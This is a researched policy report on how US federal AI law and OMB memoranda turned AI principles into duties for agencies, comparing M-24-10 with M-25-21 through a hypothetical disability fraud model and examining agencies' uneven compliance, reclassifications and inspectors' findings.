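The act grew out of a bill that Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat, introduced in March 2020 with cosponsors from both parties. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), placed no duties on private developers either, but it was stricter than the act about taxpayer-funded research.

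The enacted version only requires NSF and the Energy Department to report to Congress on options for ethics statements from funding applicants. The House bill would have made the two agencies require a statement before funding any proposal. Applicants could have been asked to describe the benefits, any foreseeable risks to society, and ways to reduce those risks. Officials would have considered the statement when reviewing the proposal and could have let it affect the award. A team developing a better way to score benefit claimants, for instance, might have had to explain what would happen to people scored wrongly.

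The weaker version is defensible because basic research has many possible uses, so an early risk statement can be guesswork, and applicants soon learn which phrases reviewers like. But an ethics statement would have been one of the few times a developer had to write down possible harms before receiving federal money.

The House bill required NIST to support research and voluntary standards in several areas, including auditing mechanisms, but the final text only permits it to, changing "shall" to "may." Congress did require NIST to support standards for testing AI for bias, which the House bill had not spelled out. The House bill also listed human-AI cooperation and forecasting of future capabilities as possible subjects for NSF grants. Congress dropped both from the list, though NSF can still fund them under broader wording.

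For congressional oversight, the House bill would have required a yearly assessment of how agencies were carrying out the strategic plan. The final act instead requires budget figures and a description of the institutes.

Other changes made the act stronger than the House bill. The act added a law enforcement subcommittee, included accountability and legal rights among the advisory committee's subjects, and mentioned civil rights groups as possible members. But the House bill, unlike the act, had no end date.

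### The defense acts of 2025 and 2026

Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, observed that Congress has passed most of its AI legislation since late 2022 inside the annual defense bill. Lawmakers treat that bill as must-pass, so it can include measures that might fail alone. The fiscal 2026 act became law on December 18, 2025. ETO, the group behind the Georgetown database, counted 37 AI-related sections in *agora ai governance tracker roundup 4*. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, counted nearly two dozen provisions, many meant to speed up adoption.

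Section 1533 is the most relevant to oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a team that must write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, covering performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles. The department will use the framework to assess all its major AI systems. Other sections require the intelligence agencies to set testing standards for common uses of AI and to track whether their systems are safe, lawful and accountable. The act also gives Congress more information about autonomous weapons.

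Section 1513 requires the department to develop physical and cybersecurity standards for AI and write them into relevant contracts. Contractors can still sell models elsewhere without meeting those standards.

The Pentagon may not apply the assessment framework as cautiously as Congress wrote it. Kraus pointed to the department's AI Acceleration Strategy, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy also sets up a "Barrier Removal Board" to remove whatever slows adoption. If the officials who write the tests see testing as one of those barriers, they can satisfy the law with a minimal framework. Congress and the Pentagon are more likely to agree on cybersecurity, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called secure use part of the department's idea of responsible AI.

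Congress can enforce a duty by restricting funds. Another section of the same act, for example, limits funds for a program to link the military's command systems until the department supplies a framework for measuring progress. The five older statutes on government AI attach no comparable condition to their safeguards.

Section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to forecast AI development, study what rivals are building, and write policies for advanced systems, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). The final text does not define AGI, though an earlier version defined it as AI that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, the department had until April 1, 2026, to set up the committee, which must meet quarterly and report to Congress by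 January 31, 2027.

The act does directly restrict some private conduct, but on the grounds of competition with China. It authorizes rules on American investment in AI, chips and powerful computing linked to China and other countries of concern, with $150 million a year for two years to carry them out. No comparable rules restrict investment in American laboratories on safety grounds.

The House passed its version of the next defense act on July 22, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators had agreed on December 8, 2026. The bill was not yet law at that point.

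### Research on safety and human control

The executive branch has set most of the research agenda in a series of plans. The first *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* came out in October 2016, together with the National Science and Technology Council's policy report. The plan's seven strategies included human-AI collaboration, safety and security, and better ways to measure and evaluate AI.

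The plan described AI systems that could work alongside a person, take over when the person was overloaded, or do the job instead. It called for research on systems that model what their users know and intend, and on displays that make complicated results understandable. For a benefits office, this might mean finding out what a caseworker needs to see, besides the flag, to notice a mistake.

The safety section discussed systems that rewrite their own software, going further than the policy report, which had set superintelligence aside. It proposed research on three problems that are still central to AI safety: how to confine such systems during evaluation, how to check that they still pursue their designers' goals, and how to infer what their users value.

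The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, began its Explainable AI program in 2017. The teams it funded built models that produced explanations of their outputs, then studied whether the explanations helped people use the models.

The Trump administration's 2019 update kept all seven strategies and added an eighth, on partnerships with industry and others. In May 2023, the Biden administration kept those eight and added a ninth, on international collaboration. It also treated human-AI teaming as a science of its own that needed measures of how well the person and the system perform together, and it acknowledged existential risk from AGI as a long-term concern. The government's written research goals changed much less across three presidencies than its rules for agencies did.

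The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, as Trump's January order on AI had directed. Most of the plan concerned faster innovation, data centers and exports, but it also recommended a DARPA-led program on interpretability, control and robustness, with help from CAISI and NSF. Interpretability research is the effort to understand what happens inside a model. Control research seeks ways to keep a system within limits even if it behaves badly, and a robust system keeps working under unusual conditions or attack. The plan also recommended that the next national research strategy prioritize these subjects.

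The plan also recommended testbeds, more research on evaluating models, and NIST guidance to help agencies test AI for their own purposes. It called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the risk framework. The plan consists of recommendations and came with no budget, so each program still needed an agency to start it and money from Congress or existing funds.

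### The money

The National AI Initiative Act authorized about $6.3 billion over fiscal years 2021 to 2025. An authorization permits Congress to provide money later, so these figures don't show what was spent. The act authorized $4.8 billion for NSF, $1.15 billion for the Energy Department, $391 million for NIST and $10 million for an AI center at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The final version dropped the House bill's ethics statements but kept its amounts for the three main agencies.

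Most of this authorized funding was for AI research and education in general. About 6 percent was for NIST, which had to write the risk framework and support standards for bias testing.

NSF's AI institutes are a clearer example of the research the government has paid for. In May 2023 the foundation announced $140 million for seven new institutes, bringing the total to 25. One of them, led by the University of Maryland, studies trustworthy AI in law and society with $20 million from NSF and NIST. In July 2025, under Trump, NSF and private partners announced another $100 million for institutes, including one at Brown University that works on AI assistants people can safely trust.

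In 2023, a smaller NSF program focused on safety offered $20 million, jointly with the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, for research on learning systems that stay safe in unfamiliar conditions. That is a useful sum for university laboratories, but less than half of one percent of what Congress authorized for NSF's AI work over five years.

Researchers also need computing power to examine large models independently of the companies that build them. The Initiative Act set up a task force to plan a shared national resource, and in January 2023 the task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. NSF started a pilot a year later with computing time and other contributions from agencies and companies. The Action Plan supported continuing the pilot.

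The largest threat to this research was the Trump administration's proposal to cut NSF's overall budget for fiscal 2026 by more than half, to $3.9 billion, though the administration listed AI among the fields it wanted to protect. Congress rejected most of the cut in January 2026 and gave NSF about $8.75 billion, slightly less than the year before.

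## How did principles become duties for federal agencies?

Congress ordered OMB in 2020 to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI, but left most of the contents to the executive branch. OMB drew those contents largely from principles that the White House had published since 2020, none of which carried a penalty. The resulting memorandum, M-24-10 of March 2024, required agencies to adopt specific practices in their most consequential uses of AI or stop using the AI system. The second Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with a version that kept most of the practices but gave agencies more room to decide that the practices don't apply.

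### From principles to practices

Executive Order 13859, which President Trump signed in February 2019, mostly concerned research, data and American leadership in AI. It also required OMB to advise agencies on regulating AI outside government. OMB did so in November 2020 with memorandum M-21-06, which listed ten principles for regulators, including public trust, public participation, fairness and disclosure. OMB also asked regulators to avoid rules that would needlessly slow innovation. The guidance did not cover agencies' own use of AI.

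Executive Order 13960 filled that gap in December 2020 with nine principles, which *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) lists in full. In short, an agency's AI should be lawful, purposeful, accurate, safe, understandable, traceable, regularly monitored, transparent and accountable. The order explains these principles a little more concretely. For example, agencies should make clear who is responsible for what, and keep a way to switch off an application that doesn't work as intended. But an official who had to make a fraud model "understandable" could comply with a forty-page technical annex or with one sentence on a form. Neither President Biden nor President Trump has revoked the order, and in 2022 Congress directed OMB to take its principles into account.

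The Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, under President Biden. Despite its name, it had no legal force. Its five principles were safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback". It went further than most earlier lists by describing practices for each principle. For example, it recommended testing a system against the human procedure it would replace, and being prepared not to use the system.

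The wording on human review shows how one of these expectations became a duty:

- **The Blueprint (October 2022)** said people should have "timely human consideration and remedy by a fallback and escalation system" if a system failed, made an error or affected them in a way they wanted to contest.
- **Executive Order 14110 (October 2023)** told OMB to require minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect rights or safety. Where appropriate, these were to include human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions.
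- **M-24-10 (March 2024)** turned this into an instruction. OMB's director, Shalanda Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that agencies "must provide timely human consideration and potential remedy", but only where practicable and consistent with law, and with a remedy only "if appropriate".
- **M-25-21 (April 2025)** is the current version. Young's successor, Russell Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, requires agencies to make sure that people can get "a timely human review" of decisions made with AI and can appeal harmful ones, but only "when appropriate".

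The duty became firmer but narrower. The Blueprint addressed companies as well as the government, while OMB can bind only agencies. The 2025 wording also omits the fallback system, which would have let people reach a human when the software failed.

Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to M-24-10, so the history she and Selbst tell is partly about her own work. But their claim that the Blueprint directly shaped the memorandum is easy to check, because they print the two passages on testing side by side and several phrases match word for word. They trace the ideas to 2014, when civil rights groups, researchers and the Obama White House began to examine how data-driven decisions could harm people in areas such as housing, credit and employment.

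Order 14110 also required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and developers of the largest models to report to the government. OMB published a draft of M-24-10 two days after Biden signed the order, so its staff must have started work before the signing. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) gives December 5, 2023, as the deadline for public comments. The final memorandum came out on March 28, 2024, the order's 150-day deadline.

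Friedler and Selbst call such a document an "intermediate instrument". It has to be specific enough for officials to follow but general enough to suit a department that detects invasive bullfrogs and one that assesses veterans' risk of suicide. OMB could have chosen a different design. NIST's voluntary framework lets each organization decide how much risk to accept, so one with a high tolerance could adopt the framework and change little. Canada gives its departments a questionnaire that produces a risk score, and higher scores require stricter procedures and approval from more senior officials. A department can lower its score by taking extra precautions. OMB instead sets a list of practices that an agency may skip only with a waiver.

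### The two memoranda compared

Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, but M-24-10 was also based on two statutes and stayed in force. Three days later he signed Order 14179, which gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10. Vought issued M-25-21 on April 3, ten days late.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI, a single category |
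| "Principal basis" test | Part of both definitions, but OMB presumed that listed uses qualified if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome | Part of the definition and also of the presumption for listed uses |
| Who can decide that a listed use doesn't qualify | Only the chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment, with a report to OMB within 30 days | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing; OMB can request the decision |
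| Impact assessment | Purpose, benefits, risks and data; the agency should not use the AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Purpose, benefits, data, costs and effects on rights; an official signs to accept the risk |
| Testing before use | In conditions as close as possible to real ones | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Independent review | By an agency office not directly involved in development | By an agency reviewer not involved in development |
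| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review and new tests at least once a year | Ongoing, with periodic human review "where feasible" |
| Human oversight | The agency identifies decisions the AI may not make without a person; a fail-safe is mandatory where nobody can step in immediately | Oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases"; a fail-safe "when practicable" |
| Operator training | Periodic, specific to the system, and covering automation bias | Periodic and specific to the system |
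| General notice | Plain-language inventory entry, plus notice to people who use the service and are likely to feel its effects | Inventory entry only |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Yes, for rights-impacting AI | None |
| Opt-out | Where practicable, for rights-impacting AI, but not for AI used solely against fraud, cyberattacks or crime | None |
| Human review and appeal | Where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | When appropriate, for all high-impact AI |
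| Discrimination checks | Test for disparities between groups and for proxies; reduce harmful disparities; stop if unlawful discrimination remains a risk | Describe data on protected groups; assess effects on civil rights; plan for harms such as unlawful discrimination |
| Public feedback | Consult affected communities | Offer a way to submit feedback, where appropriate |
| Waivers | From the chief AI officer personally, if a practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Same |
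| Deadline | December 1, 2024, with extensions of up to a year | April 3, 2026 |
| Main exemptions | Intelligence agencies, national security systems, product evaluations and controlled tests | Intelligence agencies, national security systems and limited pilots |

### What the new version kept and dropped

The new text keeps the strictest rule, which requires an agency to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply unless it has a waiver. It also keeps the definition of AI, the chief AI officers, the inventories and the basic list of practices, although it is about a third shorter. Friedler and Selbst found "a surprising degree of continuity" overall, and they attribute some of it to people who stayed in or returned to government. Lynne Parker, for instance, worked on AI in the White House science office under Trump, then Biden, then Trump again.

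They identify two main changes. The government dropped adverse-decision notices and opt-outs, showing less concern for individual rights as distinct from overall risk. It also paid less attention to discrimination. M-24-10 had directed agencies to reduce harmful disparities even where these might be legal, while M-25-21 mentions only unlawful discrimination.

The two memoranda support this, but they differ in three ways that Friedler and Selbst do not discuss. M-25-21 dropped the general notice to people using a service that relies on AI. It let officials below the chief AI officer decide that a listed use isn't high-impact. It also narrowed the presumption, which casts doubt on their conclusion that the set of covered systems stayed "largely consistent".

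M-24-10 required agencies to presume that a listed use, such as fraud detection, was covered if the AI significantly influenced the outcome, and to justify any exception. M-25-21 applies the presumption only if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision. A listed use that meets this condition would nearly always meet the definition of high-impact AI anyway, so the presumption now adds little.

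The list of uses presumed to be high-impact also became shorter. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* noted that it no longer includes election infrastructure or copying a person's likeness without consent. The list also omits emotion detection, child custody recommendations, and most uses in education. Such systems can still be high-impact under the general definition, but agencies no longer presume that they are.

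A few requirements became stronger. Appeals now cover systems that M-24-10 would have classed only as safety-impacting. Someone must also see any comments from the independent reviewer and then sign the impact assessment to accept the system's risk. Auditors and members of Congress therefore have a specific person to question if the system fails.

Vought told agencies to let trained officials accept such risks at the "lowest appropriate level", and encouraged them to choose officials responsible for a program's results. These officials know their programs better than a chief AI officer does. But the head of an anti-fraud program who has promised large savings has a strong reason to accept the risk.

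### The reasons each administration gave

Young wrote in her memorandum that agencies had to manage the particular risks of relying on AI to inform or carry out decisions, especially when those decisions affected the public's rights and safety. She presented the safeguards as a condition for using AI well, and also told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to its use.

The Trump administration emphasized speed and competition. Order 14179 made it national policy to strengthen American "global AI dominance". The White House fact sheet *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) recast chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates" who would no longer oversee "layers of bureaucracy". In a White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption largely on unnecessary bureaucracy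 and outdated buying procedures.

These reasons help explain the shorter text and the wider delegation of decisions. They explain the removal of adverse-decision notices less well, because agencies generally already write to people whose benefits they cut and could add a sentence about AI. Vought gave no specific reason for dropping the notices, though he wrote that rapid innovation must not come at the expense of the American people.

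### A disability claim under both memoranda

Suppose a federal agency that pays disability benefits buys a model trained on past fraud cases. The model scores each claim from 0 to 100, and claims above 80 go to an investigator who can suspend payments. A former roofer with a back injury scores 87 because he has moved three times in a year and his doctor supports an unusually large number of claims. He moved because he had lost his home, and his doctor runs the only clinic in the county.

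Both memoranda cover this model, however simple, because it learns from data. Neither would cover a program that only applied rules written by people, such as one that flags everyone with three addresses in a year. They probably don't cover state offices either, such as the one that handled the unemployment claim described earlier. M-24-10 encouraged but did not require agencies to consider the minimum practices when setting conditions for grants.

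#### Deciding whether the safeguards apply

Under M-24-10, OMB would have presumed the model to be rights-impacting, because fraud detection was on its list of such uses and the score heavily influences whose payments are scrutinized. The chief AI officer could have overridden that presumption, but only with a written risk assessment, a report to OMB and a public summary.

Fraud detection is also on the M-25-21 list. But the program's manager could write to the chief AI officer that the investigator's findings, not the score, are the principal basis for suspending payments. Vought warned that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", but he also noted that AI can be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the outcome. If the chief AI officer lets the manager's conclusion stand, none of the minimum practices apply, and the agency only has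 to publish a summary of its reasoning, as far as law and government policy allow.

#### Before launch

If the model counts as high-impact, both memoranda require an impact assessment, testing and an independent review. Suppose the vendor says the model catches 90 percent of fraud and wrongly flags only 5 percent of honest claims. Among 100,000 claims, of which 1 percent are fraudulent, it would flag 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones. About 85 percent of the people under investigation would be honest. The agency could discover this by testing the model on a realistic mix of claims, even if the vendor refused to share its code.

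M-24-10 would also have required the agency to compare error rates across groups, such as older and younger claimants, and to check whether postal codes were a proxy for race. The agency would have had to consult affected communities, but not the people under investigation. For tools that detect benefits fraud, Young suggested that outside experts or civil society groups might be suitable instead.

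M-25-21 does not expressly require the comparison between groups. It also allows the agency to try the model in one region for a limited period without following the minimum practices, if the chief AI officer certifies the pilot. People should be able to opt in or out of the pilot "when possible", but this is unlikely to be possible in a fraud check because few people committing fraud would agree to take part.

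#### When the flag appears

M-24-10 required the agency to train the investigator on automation bias, the tendency to favor a computer's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. The agency also had to decide which actions the model could not take without human involvement, and suspending payments would be an obvious candidate. M-25-21 still requires training and suitable oversight but leaves more of the details to the agency.

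Suppose the investigator sees the 87, finds the three addresses and suspends the roofer's benefits. Under M-24-10, the agency had to tell the roofer that its use of AI had led to the decision, and explain how to contact someone and how to appeal if he had that right. It could delay the notice during an active law enforcement investigation. The roofer could not have opted out of the model, because the agency used it solely to detect fraud.

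Under M-25-21, he should still get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. Other laws generally require the agency to tell him that his payments are stopping, but the memorandum doesn't require the agency to mention the model. He might therefore base his appeal on his back injury when the real problem was his doctor's unusual number of patients.

He also can't sue to enforce either memorandum, because both state that they do not create rights for the public. If the agency breaks the rules, only OMB or the agency's own leaders can enforce them directly. The wording of the memoranda doesn't show whether they have done so.

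### Narrower readings in 2026

OMB does not appear to have replaced M-25-21 or its companion memo on buying AI, M-25-22, by early December 2026. The White House list of memoranda showed no replacement as of late June. But other parts of the government have interpreted two of M-25-21's main terms narrowly.

The first is "principal basis". Hiring is also on the list of presumed uses, but on August 27 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal employment policy, advised agencies that AI used to help evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported OPM's reasoning that if an official independently reviews the data, examines the logic and then adopts the AI's work, the official's review becomes the justification for the decision. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, said the advice was for "overly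 cautious" agencies that treated every use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this conclusion. He said that a tool that summarizes candidates and recommends some of them can strongly affect who gets a job, yet agencies could use it without the minimum practices. He noted that several agencies had used similar reasoning in their latest inventories.

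OPM's argument makes sense if the review is independent. An investigator who calls the roofer's landlord and doctor has reasons for a decision that don't depend on the score. But an investigator who works through fifty flags a day may do little more than accept the model's output. An agency that decides its AI is not high-impact may skip the training, testing and monitoring that could reveal the difference, so it would be relying on human review without having to show that the review worked.

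OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* still requires written notice to the chief AI officer when an agency decides that a use presumed to be high-impact isn't. It applies to hiring, so it doesn't govern how a benefits agency should classify a fraud model, but that agency could also argue that its model isn't high-impact.

The second term is "unlawful discrimination". Courts have long recognized disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. An algorithm can do this even if nobody intended it and the model isn't given a person's race. In April 2025, Trump said the doctrine violated the Constitution and ordered the government to turn away from it. Friedler and Selbst say his position misstates the law.

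On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that federal guidelines on employee selection were unlawful because they encouraged race-conscious decisions through disparate-impact liability. OPM then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The text of M-25-21 has not changed, but an agency that follows the administration's view could find a large gap between groups in a model's results and conclude there is no unlawful discrimination to mitigate.

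### Accountability through contracts

Agencies buy many of their AI systems, so their power over a vendor depends heavily on the contract. M-25-22, which OMB issued on the same day as M-25-21, replaced a Biden-era memorandum on buying AI. It requires contracts to ensure compliance with the minimum practices for high-impact uses. Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy* reported that agencies must bring together specialists in law, technology, procurement, privacy and civil liberties when they plan a purchase.

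M-25-22 also addresses vendor lock-in, in which a customer can't easily leave a supplier. Lock-in weakens oversight as well as competition. If the disability agency can't retrieve its data or move to another product, it has the authority to stop using a faulty model but little practical ability to do so.

M-25-21 also advises agencies to document a product's known limitations and the sources of its training data, test it under real conditions, and check that the vendor hasn't trained the model on the test questions. Vought encouraged these steps where practicable but did not require them for every purchase. For the fraud model, the agency could negotiate a right to test the product every few months on a sample of the agency's own closed claims, since the vendor might otherwise refuse.

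The Trump administration took a more forceful approach to ideology. Its July 2025 order against "woke AI" applies to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. According to Government Executive (2025), the first means that models should prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty. The second bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor must pay for taking the model out of service.

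OMB issued its guidance on the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), on December 11, 2025. It gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their buying policies and set up a way for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies are also to amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before exercising an option to extend them. Vendors must supply documents about training, risks and test scores, along with user guides and a way to send feedback, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*.

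Some of these measures could improve oversight regardless of the order's politics. An agency can use a vendor's test scores to look for ordinary mistakes as well as ideological ones, and staff could use the channel for reporting slanted answers to report false ones too. But neutrality is hard to test. Officials can check whether a chatbot gives the right date for a battle, but they may disagree about whether its summary of a political dispute is neutral. A vendor that wants to keep its contract may have to guess what the current administration would consider biased.

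The order also applies only to language models. If the investigator uses a chatbot to summarize the roofer's file, the chatbot's contract must include the principles and the penalty for breaking them. The fraud model that flagged the roofer is not a language model, so its vendor faces only the ordinary remedies in its contract, even if most of the model's flags are wrong.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, drafted a standard AI clause. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had major concerns about the draft's unbiased AI principles and its possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA made some changes and issued the clause around October 1, 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).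 It was to take effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless the OMB director extends it. Terms that agencies already put into contracts can last longer, because a vendor is generally bound by them until the contract ends or both sides agree to change it.

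## Do agencies follow the rules?

As far as the public record shows, many agencies follow the rules only partly. M-25-21 gave agencies until April 3, 2026, to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. Some said they had met the deadline. Others reclassified systems so that the practices no longer applied, or published nothing for months. Most of the evidence is agencies' own descriptions of their systems, which inspectors have checked in only a few cases.

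### The first orders and inventories

Compliance was already poor before OMB wrote its first AI memorandum for agencies. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University divided Executive Orders 13859 and 13960 and the AI in Government Act into 45 requirements, then searched public sources for proof that the government had carried out each one. They published their first results in a December 2022 white paper and a fuller study in 2023. According to Langevin's *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026), the 2023 study found that fewer than 40 percent of the required actions had verifiably happened, and that nearly half of agencies had not published an AI inventory even though they demonstrably used machine learning.

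This method can't detect work that an agency did but never published, so actual compliance may have been higher. But agencies were supposed to make their inventories public, so a missing inventory was itself a failure to comply.

In a December 2023 review, GAO, which could question officials, compared the AI inventories of 23 large civilian agencies with federal requirements. It told 15 of those agencies to add required information and bring their data into line with the guidance.

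Many agencies needed more time to meet M-24-10's December 2024 deadline. OMB granted year-long extensions for 206 uses, according to *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*, a post by the audit firm BABL AI. Agencies said they were struggling to arrange independent evaluations, reduce emerging risks and complete impact assessments. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reported better progress. DHS (2024) announced in December that 24 of its 29 deployed uses that affected rights or safety already followed the practices.

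### The latest inventory

OMB's consolidated inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI. Agencies classed 445 of them, or 12 percent, as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has 215 of the high-impact uses, the Justice Department 114 and DHS 55. In 2024, rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses made up 16.5 percent of the total, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

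Brookings counted 41 agencies and found that reported AI uses grew 69 percent in a year. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 56 agencies and found growth of 105 percent. GovExec's rate is probably higher because it started from the first version of the 2024 inventory, which left out several departments. Some of the growth also reflects better reporting. NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425, and it told FedScoop for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that this was mainly because it began to list research projects.

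AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from OMB's file, counts what agencies reported about each safeguard for the 445 high-impact uses:

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
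| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

These numbers don't show how many agencies broke the rules, because an agency that left a field blank may have done the work anyway, and many of the 445 systems were not yet in use. Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses and still found that more than 85 percent lacked some required information.

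OMB's file also seems to be out of date, so the true totals are probably higher. VA later filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and said it had complied, but the file shows each safeguard in the table as in place for at most 45 uses across the whole government.

Waivers are rare. One of the few in use covers a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The Energy Department waived the independent review, although it did not class the tool as high-impact.

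### The April 2026 deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by April 3 and compared some of the answers with the agencies' inventories.

| Agency | What it said or published | What the inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | All practices in place | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
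| VA | In compliance | Answers for 90 deployed uses; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Safeguards in place for its one high-impact use | Monitoring unfinished and independent review incomplete |
| State | No uses decommissioned | One pilot retired; no information on appeals for the other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Still confirming the status of its AI uses | One use downgraded; its one deployed high-impact use did not meet every requirement |
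| Energy | No comment | Both deployed high-impact uses downgraded, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant |
| General Services Administration | No use ended for noncompliance | No risk levels |
| Commerce, DHS, Health and Human Services, Justice, Transportation | No reply | No update |

FedScoop mentions no formal extensions like those of 2024, so the agencies still working on their safeguards appear to have simply missed the deadline. DHS had a partial excuse, since a government shutdown had limited its operations for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings didn't accept it, because agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

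DHS's July update generally filled in the safeguards for high-impact uses, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) also found unexplained changes. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded an identity tool for travelers and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relabeled a license plate reader as a pilot, though DHS said the reader became operational in September 2025. Limited pilots are exempt from the safeguards, so the new label could free ICE from finishing them.

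The update also revealed that ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025. The January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

### What inspectors found

Inspectors general can examine records that the public never sees. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reported that the tax inspector general reviewed five AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and found testing documents for only one. IRS staff said they had checked the quality of the data but "did not prioritize" writing down their procedures. Without those records, an auditor can't confirm that the checks happened or were adequate. The IRS agreed to improve and promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline.

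The inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) found more basic problems. The agency had no finished AI strategy, had never convened its AI governance board and had no process for identifying high-impact uses. Its inventory also omitted a model it was testing to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general thought the model was high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, and its deputy chief information officer said it was building the necessary risk management.

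DHS did better in a GAO review, which found in February 2026 that the department's inventory contained the required information. GAO checked the inventory for completeness and did not establish whether the systems worked. An earlier audit by the department's inspector general found that DHS had left 66 uses from an internal list out of its public reports without formal justification. EconoTimes reported both findings in *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

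### Facial recognition before the safeguards were complete

ICE began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify on May 20, 2025. To identify someone, an officer photographs the person's face, fingerprints or identity document. The app sends the picture to CBP, whose systems compare it with government records. The officer then sees possible matches and biographical details.

If the system picks the wrong record, an officer could mistake a citizen for someone the government wants to deport. In the version published in January 2026, DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* classed the app as deployed and high-impact, but listed each of these as still in progress:

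- testing before deployment
- the impact assessment and independent review
- monitoring
- a fail-safe
- an appeal process

Under "potential impacts", the entry said that ICE would identify them during the impact assessment. By then, officers had been using the app for eight months.

M-25-21 did not yet require ICE to stop using the app over the unfinished safeguards, because the April 3 deadline was still more than two months away. After that date, ICE would have to stop unless it had finished the safeguards or had a waiver. FedScoop described the app as still in use in April, but DHS published no update until July, so for about three months the public could not tell whether ICE was complying.

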